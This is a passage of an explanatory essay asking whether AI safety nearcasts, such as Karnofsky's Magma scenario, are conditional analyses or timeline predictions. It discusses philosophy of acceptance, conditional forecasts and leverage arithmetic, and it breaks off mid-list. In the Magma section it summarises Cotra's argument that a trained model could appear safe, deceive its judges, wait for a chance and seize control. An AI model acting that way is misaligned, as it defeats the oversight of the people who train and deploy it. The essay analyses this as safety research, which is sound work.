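# Whether AI safety nearcasts are conditional analyses or disguised timeline predictions

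## What an AI safety nearcast is

An AI safety nearcast is a strategic analysis that assumes the key events in AI development will happen in a world otherwise similar to today's. Its purpose is to work out what an AI company, a government or a funder should do in that case. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the method in August 2022, and other researchers have since used it to compare safety techniques. People who write nearcasts present the early arrival of these events as a planning assumption, while some critics think it is an implicit prediction. The dispute involves a few terms from AI forecasting that are easy to confuse.

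### Transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI" for AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) explains that most people who heard this definition imagined something far too small, because it reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. A profitable new industry would therefore not count as transformative. Karnofsky often has a more specific system in mind, PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which is AI that can do essentially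 all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

A timeline, in this field, is a person's probability distribution over when AI reaches some milestone. In conversation, people usually give a single number, which can mean different things. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines the two meanings that matter most here. The modal year is when the forecaster thinks the milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median date is the time by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of having arrived.

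These would coincide if timelines were symmetrical, but timelines rarely are, because transformative AI cannot arrive in the past but could easily take decades longer than expected or never arrive. The hypothetical timeline below has the typical shape, with an early peak and a long tail.

| Year from now | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
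| 2 | 15% | 23% |
| 3 | 12% | 35% |
| 4 | 9% | 44% |
| 5 | 7% | 51% |
| 6 | 6% | 57% |
| 7 | 5% | 62% |
| 8 | 4% | 66% |
| 9 | 3% | 69% |
| 10 | 3% | 72% |
| Later or never | 28% | |

Year 2 is the modal year because no other year has a higher chance. The cumulative chance does not pass 50% until late in year 5, so the median date falls about three years after the modal year. Someone with this timeline can consistently say that year 2 is the most likely year for AI to arrive and that there is a 77% chance it will not have arrived by the end of that year. The average date can't help choose between the mode and the median, because it is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that AI never arrives.

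The median date and the modal year can also change separately. Suppose the forecaster becomes slightly more doubtful and moves two percentage points from each of years 3, 4 and 5 to the "later or never" row. The median moves to year 6, but the modal year stays the same. Something similar happened with the scenario AI 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario kept its date partly because 2027 was still its lead author's modal year after the median had moved to 2028.

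Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, which may be fast or slow. Its speed is a separate question from when human-level AI arrives, so a person can expect early arrival and a slow takeoff, or late arrival and a fast one. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast as the arrival date, though it gets far less attention.

### Karnofsky's proposal

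In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky (2022) wrote that he believed AI could make this the most important century in human history, but found it hard to say what anyone should do about it, because many actions that help on one theory of how things will go do harm on another. For example, if the main danger is that the wrong company or government builds powerful AI first, it can look sensible to help a more trustworthy developer move faster. But moving faster makes developers more likely to lose control of their systems, and if that is the main danger, they should slow down and cooperate.

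A funder choosing between such actions needs to know, for instance, how serious the threat is from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. That depends on what the technology looks like when transformative AI arrives, who is building it, how far safety research has got and how seriously people take the risk. All of these are uncertain for an event an unknown number of decades away. In a later piece, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky noted that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to about 99%, and thought this unsurprising given how much was uncertain.

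His remedy was to hold most of the unknowns at their present values. Karnofsky defined a nearcast as an attempt to answer the key strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's". One version of the assumption is that transformative AI comes soon and from methods like those that AI companies already concentrate on. The general definition requires only the similarity and doesn't mention a date. Early arrival is the most natural way to meet that requirement, since the longer AI takes, the more the rest of the world will have changed.

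The name comes from "nowcasting". The American polling site FiveThirtyEight ran a Now-Cast, which projected who would win an election if the vote took place that day. This is easier than projecting the real result, because it doesn't require guessing how opinion will change before the election. Karnofsky thought it "a bit much" to imagine transformative AI arriving today, so his version allows a short interval. He later compared the approach to asking what destination a ship is pointed at now before asking where it will end up. Once the advice for the near case is clear, one can ask how a later world would differ and which differences would change the advice.

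The comparison with polling overstates how much evidence nearcasters have. Election analysts get fresh polls and eventually see a result, whereas a nearcaster reasons about a single unprecedented event. Karnofsky hoped people could still learn something by repeating the exercise every so often and watching how the recommended actions change, though he declined to call even this a good feedback loop. Because "today" in the definition means the time of writing, his own nearcast starts from the AI models, companies and laws of 2022, and one written now would start from different ones.

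### The Magma scenario

Karnofsky borrowed his worked example from a colleague, Ajeya Cotra. Her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do whatever a human scientist could do at a computer. Magma trains Alex with what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks.

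Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data. It then learns to imitate what a person would do at a computer; in Cotra's simplified version, it receives an image of the screen and returns a keystroke. Finally, it is trained by reinforcement learning. Alex attempts a task and gets a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it tends to score higher. The trainers deliberately vary the tasks. Alex might earn reward for solving hard mathematics problems quickly, for writing code that is efficient and readable, for giving answers that human judges believe to be true, or for offering business advice that sounds reasonable and works when followed. In some games, the trainers might leave an opening to cheat and score a dishonest win well below an honest loss. People don't have to score every task themselves, since the points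 in a game can serve as the reward.

AI companies had already used all of these techniques by 2022. Magma's project differs from their earlier work in the difficulty and variety of the tasks, the quality of the data and the size of the model. The method suits a nearcast because it does not require anyone to invent a fundamentally new way of training AI. Cotra acknowledged that it might not work at all.

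Cotra worried that such training rewards whatever looks good to the judges, who make mistakes. A model that understood its own situation well enough would score highest by always appearing safe and deceiving people when that raised its score. Once Magma had set many copies of Alex to work on research, human control would weaken, and seizing control could become the better strategy. Penalties for failed attempts might only teach the model to wait for a better opportunity. Cotra concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not if the method scaled up far enough, companies raced to build the most powerful systems possible, and they took only the most basic and obvious precautions against takeover. She adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them.

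Karnofsky kept the company, the training method and the danger, and gave Magma some room to respond. His scenario assumes the following:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they can build something like PASTA within about a year, and they have not already built it without noticing.
- The route to it is human feedback on diverse tasks.
- Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety's sake without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one in the meantime. Either it has a large lead or its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is.
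- Little else has changed since 2022. AI has many new commercial uses, but it cannot yet fully automate science, economic growth is below 30% a year (about ten times the usual world rate), and researchers still cannot say much about what goes on inside a model.

Magma's options depend heavily on how long it can delay. It would have little to decide if it couldn't delay at all, since any pause would let someone less careful take the lead. With unlimited time, it could simply wait for better safety research. A window of 6 to 24 months leaves time for extra precautions, but only those Magma can put in place quickly.

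Karnofsky's scenario also implies a fast takeoff, with hardly any stage in between, because transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much as it did in 2022. He named this as a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. He accepted it partly because one large decision about one powerful system is easier to think through than a long series of small decisions about slightly better systems.

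The series then puts its questions to this situation. Most of the technical ones appear in Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022), and later instalments take up deployment. In substance they are:

- How should Magma weigh the risk of deploying a dangerous system itself against the risk of standing by while a less careful developer deploys one?
- What should it use its first powerful systems for? Karnofsky suggests safety research, finding security holes before hostile systems exploit them, and helping governments to monitor agreements.
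- Which properties should it try to train into them? Candidates include honesty, legibility (the system helps people to follow its reasoning) and corrigibility (it lets people alter it or shut it down).
- Which techniques might produce these properties, and how could Magma tell whether they had worked? The options include setting AI systems to check one another, examining a model's internal state, and searching for situations in which it misbehaves.
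- When should Magma deploy a system, and what should an outside agency that tracks such projects do?
- Which actions would help today, and how would the advice change if AI took longer or came from other methods?

Karnofsky's overall judgement on the technical side was that the risk of misaligned AI in this scenario is "serious but not inevitable". That judgement applies to Magma under the scenario's assumptions, and it would need adjusting for a company with no lead or for a system built some other way.

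### Will, may and if

Much of the confusion about nearcasts comes from failing to distinguish three sentences. "AI will arrive soon" is a forecast, a statement of how likely something is, all things considered. A person who says it puts most of their probability on the next few years, so if AI doesn't arrive in those years, that counts against their forecast. "AI may arrive soon" is also a claim about probability, but a much weaker one. The forecaster in the table could say it about year 1, at 8%, and if AI didn't arrive that year, that would be no evidence that 8% was too high.

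"If AI arrives soon, do this" is a conditional analysis. It gives no probability of early arrival, and it isn't refuted if AI arrives later. To refute it, a critic has to show that the advice would be bad if AI did arrive early. Someone who acts on the advice, for instance by making a grant, treats early arrival as a planning assumption, something a planner takes for granted whether or not they believe it. Similarly, a school that holds a fire drill is not predicting a fire, though it presumably thinks fires are common enough to justify the drill.

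In practice, conditional assumptions and timeline estimates appear side by side. After explaining the nearcasting assumption in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky added "as a bonus" that arrival within ten years did not seem out of the question. Cotra called the Magma story "not my mainline picture" and, in the same passage, put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%. In both cases, the assumption and the estimate are compatible, and neither is a prediction that such AI will arrive by then.

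The grammar of nearcasts makes them easier to mistake for predictions. A scenario, meaning a concrete story of how events could unfold, is awkward to write in conditionals, and both authors chose the present tense with fewer caveats than usual. Karnofsky warned that he would write "the alignment problem is difficult" when he meant only that it is difficult in the picture he finds easiest to imagine. In the later piece, he marked the end of the hypothetical part with a line in capitals. Readers who see only a paragraph from the middle, quoted elsewhere, miss both the warning and the line.

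There are four main views of what a nearcast is. Its defenders hold that it is purely conditional, so people can write or use one without expecting advanced AI to arrive early. Others reply that it still depends on a timeline estimate, because nobody would put serious effort into preparing for a world they thought had almost no chance of happening. Another objection is that nearcasts favour worlds in which current methods (the training and safety techniques AI companies use at the time of writing) nearly suffice, and so draw attention away from harder cases. Finally, some hold that a dated scenario such as AI 2027 works as a forecast whatever its authors say, because readers will judge the date as a prediction.

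## The view that a nearcast is purely conditional

On this view, someone can write a nearcast in good faith while thinking its assumptions are probably false. People often reason from assumptions they doubt, and philosophers have explained how by distinguishing belief from acceptance.

### Believing something and accepting it for a purpose

The usual account of practical reasoning is that people pursue what they want in light of what they believe. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1992) argued that people also reason from propositions they accept in a particular context, and that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something there that they would not accept elsewhere.

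In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, Paglieri quotes and disputes one of Bratman's examples, in which a person planning building work knows only a range of possible costs for each contractor and has to decide whether to do all the work at once or in two stages. Suppose the carpenter will cost $8,000 to $12,000, the plumber $4,000 to $7,000 and the electrician $3,000 to $5,000, and the person has $22,000. The total could reach $24,000, so a cautious person takes that figure for granted and splits the work into two stages. But if a friend offered a bet on the final bill, with the closer guess winning, the same person would guess nearer the middle of the ranges, at about $19,500. It isn't inconsistent to plan on the higher figure while betting on the lower one, because running out of money halfway through would be much worse than finishing late.

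L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, by Alston, explains that for Cohen, believing something means tending to feel that it is true when the question comes up, while accepting it means having a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. People can choose their premises in a way they can't choose their beliefs, so someone who can't simply decide to believe that transformative AI is a year away can still reason from that premise for an afternoon and then drop it. Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. This matches the difference between a timeline, which spreads probability over many years, and the Magma scenario, in which the company is simply assumed to be about a year away from transformative AI.

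More recently, Soter wrote in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that a person can accept a proposition with any level of confidence in it. In her example, a lawyer accepts that a client is innocent while arguing the case, even though the evidence has convinced her that the client is guilty. The lawyer need not accept the client's innocence over brunch with friends.

In another of Bratman's examples, which is closer to nearcasting, a soldier in a war zone doubts that he will survive the day and says so in a letter that morning. He then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there to carry it out, because he could not plan the day otherwise. Karnofsky was in a similar position when he found that he could say little about what to do while everything about the arrival of transformative AI was uncertain. The soldier's doubts are also no reason to skip the planning,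 since he will need the plan only if he survives. Likewise, advice to a company in Magma's position is useful only if such a company exists.

Writing a nearcast may require even less than acceptance. For Alston, accepting something means regarding it as true, but people can also assume something for a limited purpose "without taking any stand on truth value". He imagines the captain of an American football defence who has to arrange his players before he knows what the other side will do. The captain might accept that a particular play is coming, or he might only adopt it as a working hypothesis. Bratman similarly distinguished acceptance from supposition. Working out what Magma should do requires only supposition, but a funder who bases grants on the answer is actually relying on the assumption.

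Paglieri thinks that philosophers don't need a separate attitude of acceptance to explain cases like these. On his account, the person planning the building work believes that very high costs are unlikely but possible and that they would cause serious financial trouble, which the person wants to avoid. These beliefs and this goal are enough to explain the cautious plan, which would make no sense if the person thought such costs were impossible.

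This is a good objection to Bratman's theory of the mind, but it barely weakens the conditional view of nearcasts. Paglieri and Bratman agree that the person does not expect to pay $24,000, so on either account a planning assumption is not a prediction. Paglieri adds that a sensible person who spends money on an assumption must give it at least some chance of being true. That applies to the funder, but not to someone who only works out what would follow from the assumption. A student can calculate how a ball would fall on an airless Earth without thinking there is any chance that Earth is airless.

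### What Karnofsky wrote and what he expected

Karnofsky's wording supports the conditional reading. In the piece on aligning transformative AI, he repeated his general warning about the present tense, saying that he used it for convenience and "I don't mean to imply confidence". He described the question of how likely an AI takeover was as an easier version of the real question, "conditional on a nearcast rather than a forecast". He then limited his claim to the scenario, saying that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of takeover "in this nearcast" below 10% or above 90%.

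Disclaimers are weak evidence, though, because a writer can add them to a prediction to avoid blame if it fails. Better evidence is that Karnofsky thought the scenario's very fast takeoff was probably wrong. In a footnote he explained that he expected the transition to be much faster than the vast majority of people imagine, but not quite as fast as the scenario implied. A forecaster who thinks part of a forecast is wrong will normally change it. Karnofsky kept the fast takeoff because it made the problem easier to think about, which makes sense if it was an assumption rather than a prediction. He also expected any nearcast "to look pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight.

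Karnofsky's published timeline is stronger evidence, because it corresponds to the bet in the building example. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he gave more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He does not seem to have publicly revised these figures before he proposed nearcasting in August 2022, so his median date was then almost four decades away. He also wrote that the steady growth of the world economy over the past two centuries made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

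These figures give a rough estimate of the probability he assigned to the near case. If a 10% chance is spread evenly over the 15 years from 2021 to 2036, each year gets about 0.7%, and the five years after August 2022 get between 3% and 4%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because he said "more than" 10%, or lower, because he was sceptical about very early dates. Either way, a world in which Magma was a year from transformative AI was far from his central expectation. When he contrasted nearcasting with planning around a best guess about the world, his example of a best guess had transformative AI 30 years away.

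Karnofsky also defended the timeline with evidence that has almost no bearing on the nearcast. One Open Philanthropy report left out nearly everything specific to AI. It estimated the chance of building advanced AI only from how long people had been trying, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Another report extrapolated the long-run acceleration of economic growth and projected explosive growth some time between 2043 and 2065. He used these reports to argue that his higher figures were not too wild to take seriously.

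If a critic showed that the first report's figures should be half as high, Karnofsky might have to lower his timeline estimates, but he would have no reason to change his advice about whether Magma should set AI systems to check one another. That advice depends on how such systems behave under training and on how long the company can delay. Conversely, a discovery that mutual checking doesn't work would change the advice but provide little evidence about when a company like Magma will exist. If the nearcast were a disguised timeline prediction, evidence about either the timeline or the advice would bear directly on the other.

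### Reasons that do not depend on an early date

A critic could still ask why anyone would analyze a scenario they considered so unlikely. One of Karnofsky's reasons, that worlds with early arrival are higher-stakes, depends on giving those worlds some probability. His other reasons would hold even for someone who was sure that transformative AI was decades away.

A detailed analysis of one scenario is a useful starting point for analyzing others. Suppose a nearcast recommends that Magma spend most of its extra months testing for deception. An analyst who expects transformative AI in 2050 can ask which features of 2050 would change that recommendation, such as far better tools for examining a model's internal state, or an agency with the power to inspect AI companies. Changing a finished analysis one step at a time is easier than first inventing the whole world of 2050. The starting point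 is less useful if something quite different eventually replaces current methods, because little of the original analysis will then carry over. This limits how widely the method applies, regardless of when the analyst expects transformative AI.

Concreteness is also useful whatever the timeline. Karnofsky began with a single large decision because it was simple, and meant to generalise from it to a long series of smaller ones. Starting with the simple case did not imply that he expected events to unfold that way.

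The third benefit, the feedback loop, requires transformative AI not to arrive soon. Karnofsky thought that people might learn more from repeating the exercise than from continually refining a plan for a world 30 years away, but they can keep repeating it only while transformative AI hasn't arrived. It would be odd to recommend nearcasting for this benefit if its premise were a prediction, because the prediction would have to be wrong for years.

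Being conditional does not make a nearcast's advice reliable. Karnofsky conceded that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that nearcasts seemed bound to be much less trustworthy than good work in the natural sciences. But he argued that the case against such reasoning was weaker than people supposed, partly because earlier futurists had rarely used practices that now look sensible, such as assigning numerical probabilities to their predictions.

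He also thought that much depended on choosing the right level of detail. Forecasters can reasonably predict that average global temperatures will rise over several decades, though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. By the same reasoning, a nearcaster should trust a broad claim, such as the claim that Magma will have trouble telling an honest system from one that only appears honest, more than the exact order of events.

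### Two forecasts on the same premise

A nearcast's probabilities are a harder test of the conditional view than its advice, because they look more like predictions. In 2022, Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann published a detailed response to Karnofsky's piece on alignment. They kept his premise that Magma is about a year from transformative AI and has 6 months to 2 years for extra precautions.

They then asked how likely Magma was, given all this, to avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Lifland's answer was 25%, with an interval of 10% to 50%. Siegmann's was 56%, with an interval of 42% to 78%. The intervals are unusual in that each forecaster was 90% confident that their own estimate would end up inside the interval if they spent a few more months thinking about the question full-time. The 25% and 56% figures are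 "independent impressions", their term for each person's view before adjusting for what other people thought.

Lifland built his figure by adding up possible routes to success. He was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually have to build an AI that people could safely hand full control of the future, so he counted only routes to that goal:

| Route to success | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
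| Theoretical insights that nobody has foreseen | 10% |
| A general theory of how goal-directed agents work | 5% |
| A makeshift combination of existing ideas that turns out to be enough | 5% |
| Tools that find where an AI represents human values and direct it towards them | 5% |
| Total | 25% |

Adding the routes this way assumes they do not overlap. Lifland called the individual numbers very rough and stressed that the total applied to a fairly cautious company with at least 6 months to spare. He might have been significantly more pessimistic without those conditions, and more optimistic with longer timelines.

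Siegmann set a lower bar for success. For simplicity, she assumed that Magma would avoid catastrophe if its AI was intent-aligned, which roughly means that the AI tries to do what its operators want. She gave a 10% to 60% chance that the AI would be intent-aligned without months of extra work. If it wasn't, she thought there was a 50% chance that Magma would have advanced AI assistants to help fix the problem. She put the chance of fixing it at 50% to 90% with such assistants and 10% without them.

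At the midpoints of Siegmann's ranges, the chance of fixing a misaligned system is half of 70% plus half of 10%, or 40%. The chance of success is then the 35% of cases that go well by default plus 40% of the remaining 65%, or 61%. Siegmann combined the ranges in a tool called Guesstimate and got 56%. A combination that gave more weight to the lower end of the 10% to 60% range than to the upper end would explain the difference.

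The calculation also helps explain why the two forecasters disagreed. If Siegmann had given no chance to alignment by default, her estimate would have been about 40%, still well above Lifland's 25%. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from their different standards, since an AI that tries to follow instructions may be much easier to build than one that can safely be given control of everything. Lifland guessed that Karnofsky's figure was roughly 50%, though Karnofsky had not stated one. These disagreements are all about alignment, so better evidence about when transformative AI will arrive would not settle them.

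### Why the forecasts fit any timeline

A forecast can be conditional and still be a precise number. If *p* is the probability that Magma's situation ever arises, then the probability that it arises and ends in catastrophe is *p* multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given the premise, which Lifland puts at 75% and Siegmann at 44%. Neither forecaster gave a value for *p*, so the values in the first column below are only illustrative.

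| Chance that the premise holds (*p*) | Chance that it holds and catastrophe follows, using Lifland's figure | The same, using Siegmann's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75% | 0.44% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 22% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 39.6% |

Lifland's 25% is compatible with any of these rows. Dividing the chance of catastrophe by *p* always gives 75%, so nobody can infer from his forecast how likely he thought the premise was. The calculation fails only when *p* is zero, because the standard definition of conditional probability would then require dividing by zero.

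A refundable bet works the same way. Suppose a ticket costs $25 and pays $100 if Magma avoids catastrophe, and the seller refunds the $25 if Magma's situation never arises. If *p* is the probability that the situation arises, a buyer who accepts Lifland's figure of 25% has an expected gain of *p* × (25% × $100 − $25), which is zero whatever *p* is. If transformative AI arrives late, or from some other method, the buyer gets the $25 back.

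Readers can infer even less from the forecasts about the chance of early arrival on its own, because the premise also requires transformative AI to come from a particular training method and the leading company to have a safe delay of between 6 months and 2 years. Someone who gives early arrival a 90% chance and thinks a tenth of early worlds fit the rest of the premise would put *p* at 9%. So would someone who gives early arrival an 18% chance and thinks half of early worlds fit. These two people could agree on every number in Lifland and Siegmann's post despite having very different timelines.

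Lifland, for example, worked on an early scenario while expecting a much later date. The AI Futures Project has published a history of his estimates. In the entry closest in date to the response, from July 2022, his median date for artificial general intelligence was about 2050, and he gave it roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. A year earlier, his timeline was roughly the same as Karnofsky's, partly because he suspected that people who go into AI safety tend to expect AI too soon.

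Dropping the condition misstates Lifland's estimate. His 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe applies only to worlds in which Magma's situation arises. An overall figure would also have to include the worlds in which it never does, and his response gave no estimate for those. If *p* were 10%, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe could be from 2.5% to 92.5%, depending on how the other worlds turned out. Even if *p* were 90%, it could be from 22.5% to 32.5%.

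To gauge how much work on AI risk matters, Lifland and Siegmann also estimated how much the risk would rise if half the people doing that work, weighted by talent, disappeared. They measured the rise as a share of the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe. Lifland estimated 3%, with an interval of 0.5% to 10%, and Siegmann estimated 0.4%, with an interval of 0.1% to 2%. Applied to their forecasts for Magma, these estimates would raise Lifland's risk from 75% to 75.75% and Siegmann's from 44% to about 44.2%. Like the forecasts, these effects apply within the scenario, so a funder who wanted to know the overall value of the work would also have to account for *p*.

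The two of them worried about how people would use the exercise. They thought explicit scenarios could help researchers and policymakers choose between projects, but wrote that each story was unlikely to reflect reality and that such stories "will be taken too seriously". They said they would regret it if readers mistook the post for a promising plan to reduce the risk significantly, since they expected many of the suggested strategies to fail. This concern goes beyond the date, because a reader could understand that Magma is hypothetical and still put too much trust in the advice.

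They left the plausibility of the premise for further research, and they had a reason to doubt its assumption that a company in Magma's position would have between 6 months and 2 years to take precautions. The company might have more than 2 years if AI companies can cooperate, or less than 6 months if they compete and steal one another's secrets, so a time in between might be unlikely.

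## The view that a nearcast depends on a timeline estimate

Advice that begins "if AI arrives soon" can be sound no matter how unlikely early arrival is. But a grant or a year of someone's career spent preparing for early arrival can't also be spent preparing for later arrival. Paglieri observes that sensible people spend money only on assumptions with some chance of being true, but any probability above zero meets that standard, so it is too weak to guide a budget. Critics of the purely conditional view therefore argue that anyone who uses a nearcast to direct money or careers relies on an estimate of when AI will arrive, whether or not they write it down.

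The critics are right that a nearcast depends on a timeline estimate, but the estimated probability of that timeline can be surprisingly low and still justify the nearcast. How low depends on leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if the timeline proves correct.

### The break-even rule

Suppose AI arrives either early, with probability *p*, or late, with probability 1 − *p*. A planner has one more unit of effort, such as a grant or a year of work, and can aim it at early worlds or late ones, but effort aimed at one kind achieves nothing in the other. Let *L*, the leverage of early worlds relative to late ones, be the good that a unit aimed at early worlds does if AI arrives early, divided by the good that a unit aimed at late worlds does if AI arrives late.

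The expected good is then *p* × *L* for the early option and 1 − *p* for the later one. The unit belongs to early worlds when

*p* × *L* > 1 − *p*

Adding *p* to both sides gives *p* × (1 + *L*) > 1, and so

*p* > 1 / (1 + *L*)

| Leverage of early worlds (*L*) | Probability above which the next unit of effort belongs to them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |

The planner works on whichever kind of world is more likely when *L* is 1. But when *L* is 9, even a planner who is 85% sure that AI will arrive late should aim the next unit at early arrival.

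If the probability *p* is known, the same inequality requires the leverage *L* to be at least (1 − *p*) / *p*. Karnofsky's published timeline implies a *p* of 3% to 4% for the five years after August 2022, so *L* would have to be at least 24 to 32. That is a demanding requirement if leverage is the only justification for nearcasting, though Karnofsky also had reasons that don't depend on the date.

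The rule also explains why people with very different timelines can agree on what to do. If *L* is 9, someone who gives early arrival a 15% chance and someone who gives it 90% should both aim their next unit at early worlds. *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) similarly complains that forecasts get too much attention, arguing that most timeline updates don't matter to anyone who has a strong intervention. This is true of people far from the threshold, but a planner with *L* = 3 who moves from 20% to 30% has crossed it and should change plans.

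Work aimed at one kind of world usually has some effect in the other, and this changes the threshold. Suppose *L* = 3, work aimed at early worlds is still worth half a unit if AI arrives late, and work aimed at later worlds comes too late to help if AI arrives early. The early option is then worth 3*p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*), and the threshold falls from 25% to 14%. If the early work instead does half a unit of harm in later worlds, the threshold rises to 33%.

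If AI takes longer to arrive, a research community formed to study near-term dangers can move on to other problems. But a very visible effort to prepare for early AI could also discredit the people behind it when nothing happens on schedule, making it harder for them to get attention when AI is closer.

### Diminishing returns

If *L* did not depend on how much effort went into early worlds, every planner above the threshold should put all their effort into those worlds. In practice, the first people to study a problem take the most useful questions, so *L* falls as more people join them.

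Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then adds about as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher matters ten times as much in the smaller field.

Under this assumption, consider a funder who controls all the effort and for whom *L* would be 3 if it were split equally. The best share for early worlds is

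*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

At *p* = 10%, the share for early worlds is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Under the simple rule they would have received nothing, because 10% is below the 25% threshold. At *p* = 25%, the threshold itself, the share is half. Diminishing returns therefore justify dividing work between early and late arrival instead of choosing one, even for a funder who thinks one of them quite unlikely.

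Cotton-Barratt also tried to put numbers on the comparison. He defined "soon" as within two decades, which from 2015 meant by about 2035, and "later" as the five decades after that. He then collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where he worked. By the median estimates:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, which makes the chance of "soon" about 18% if the two periods cover every case.
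- Extra work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon problem, because people had a better idea of what would help.
- The later problem would receive ten times as much work in total before anyone needed the solution.

Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable. Under the break-even rule, *L* was 15 and the threshold was about 6%, well below 18%.

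His second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a field which grows by 1% today stays 1% larger than it would have been. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much as the earlier one, which makes *L* equal to 3 and puts the threshold at 25%. Because 18% is below that threshold, work on the later problem comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

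Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs were also very uncertain. The five estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and at 1.4 the first model favours later work too. He cautiously concluded that neither kind of work was better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the field might be neglecting early arrival even though nearly everyone thought it was less likely.

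### Why early worlds might have high leverage

Karnofsky made the argument for leverage when he proposed nearcasting. If transformative AI arrives especially soon, people will have little time to react to events, so thinking about them in advance is worth more. An early arrival will also surprise most of the world, leaving more of the useful work to the few who were paying attention. He did not give a value for *L*.

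The AI safety researcher Greenblatt set out the argument more fully in a comment on an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had urged people to plan for a wide range of arrival dates. Greenblatt agreed about the range but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave several reasons why effort does more good there:

- Fewer people are working on early arrival now.
- People can aim their work more precisely at a world that has changed less.
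- Early worlds are riskier, and he thinks that most interventions do more good in riskier worlds.
- People think better about concrete and nearby situations than about remote ones.

Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, grouped several of Greenblatt's arguments under neglectedness and tractability. On neglectedness, he noted that longer timelines give world leaders time to take up the problem and existing projects time to produce results. On tractability, he noted that if AI arrives soon, people probably already know which companies and countries will build it, what techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office. This is close to the definition of a nearcast, which assumes a world similar to today's, where people can already name the main actors. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists being better able to "nearcast" the development of advanced AI as a reason to act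 on shorter timelines.

The claim about risk is less secure than the other three. A given effort usually shifts a probability more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%, so a riskier world offers more leverage only up to a point. Delaney explains how this can lead to opposite advice. Someone who thinks the overall danger is low will probably find most of it in worlds where AI arrives unusually early, and should concentrate on those worlds. But someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may find that humanity's chances are best in worlds where AI takes longer, and may do more good by improving those chances.

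Leverage can also disappear if AI arrives too soon for a person to do anything. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, asked other researchers what determines whether a person has more influence over short timelines or long ones. One respondent to his question, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, expected to have little influence on extremely short timelines and so planned to focus on those longer than four years. A student is in a similar position, as is anyone whose project needs many steps in sequence, such as an international agreement. Another consideration in the discussion was that very long timelines might be neglected too, because interest in AI safety could collapse during a slump in AI progress.

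Besides leverage, Greenblatt cited his own timeline estimate of perhaps a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development in less than two and a half years, and a 50% chance in less than five. With those probabilities, *L* needs to be only a little above 3 to justify focusing on the first period, and a little above 1 to justify focusing on the two periods together. He also expected work on short timelines to transfer well to longer ones, which lowers the thresholds further. His recommendation is a clear case of what the critics describe, because it rests openly on a timeline estimate as well as on leverage.

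### Why the answer differs for researchers and funders

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned the case for early leverage in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they called a rough research note. They set aside how likely each timeline was and compared how much good people could do in three scenarios, according to when AI fully automates AI research and development:

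- **By the end of 2027.** The world looks much as it does now. One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, governments and most industries still make limited use of AI, and takeoff is fast.
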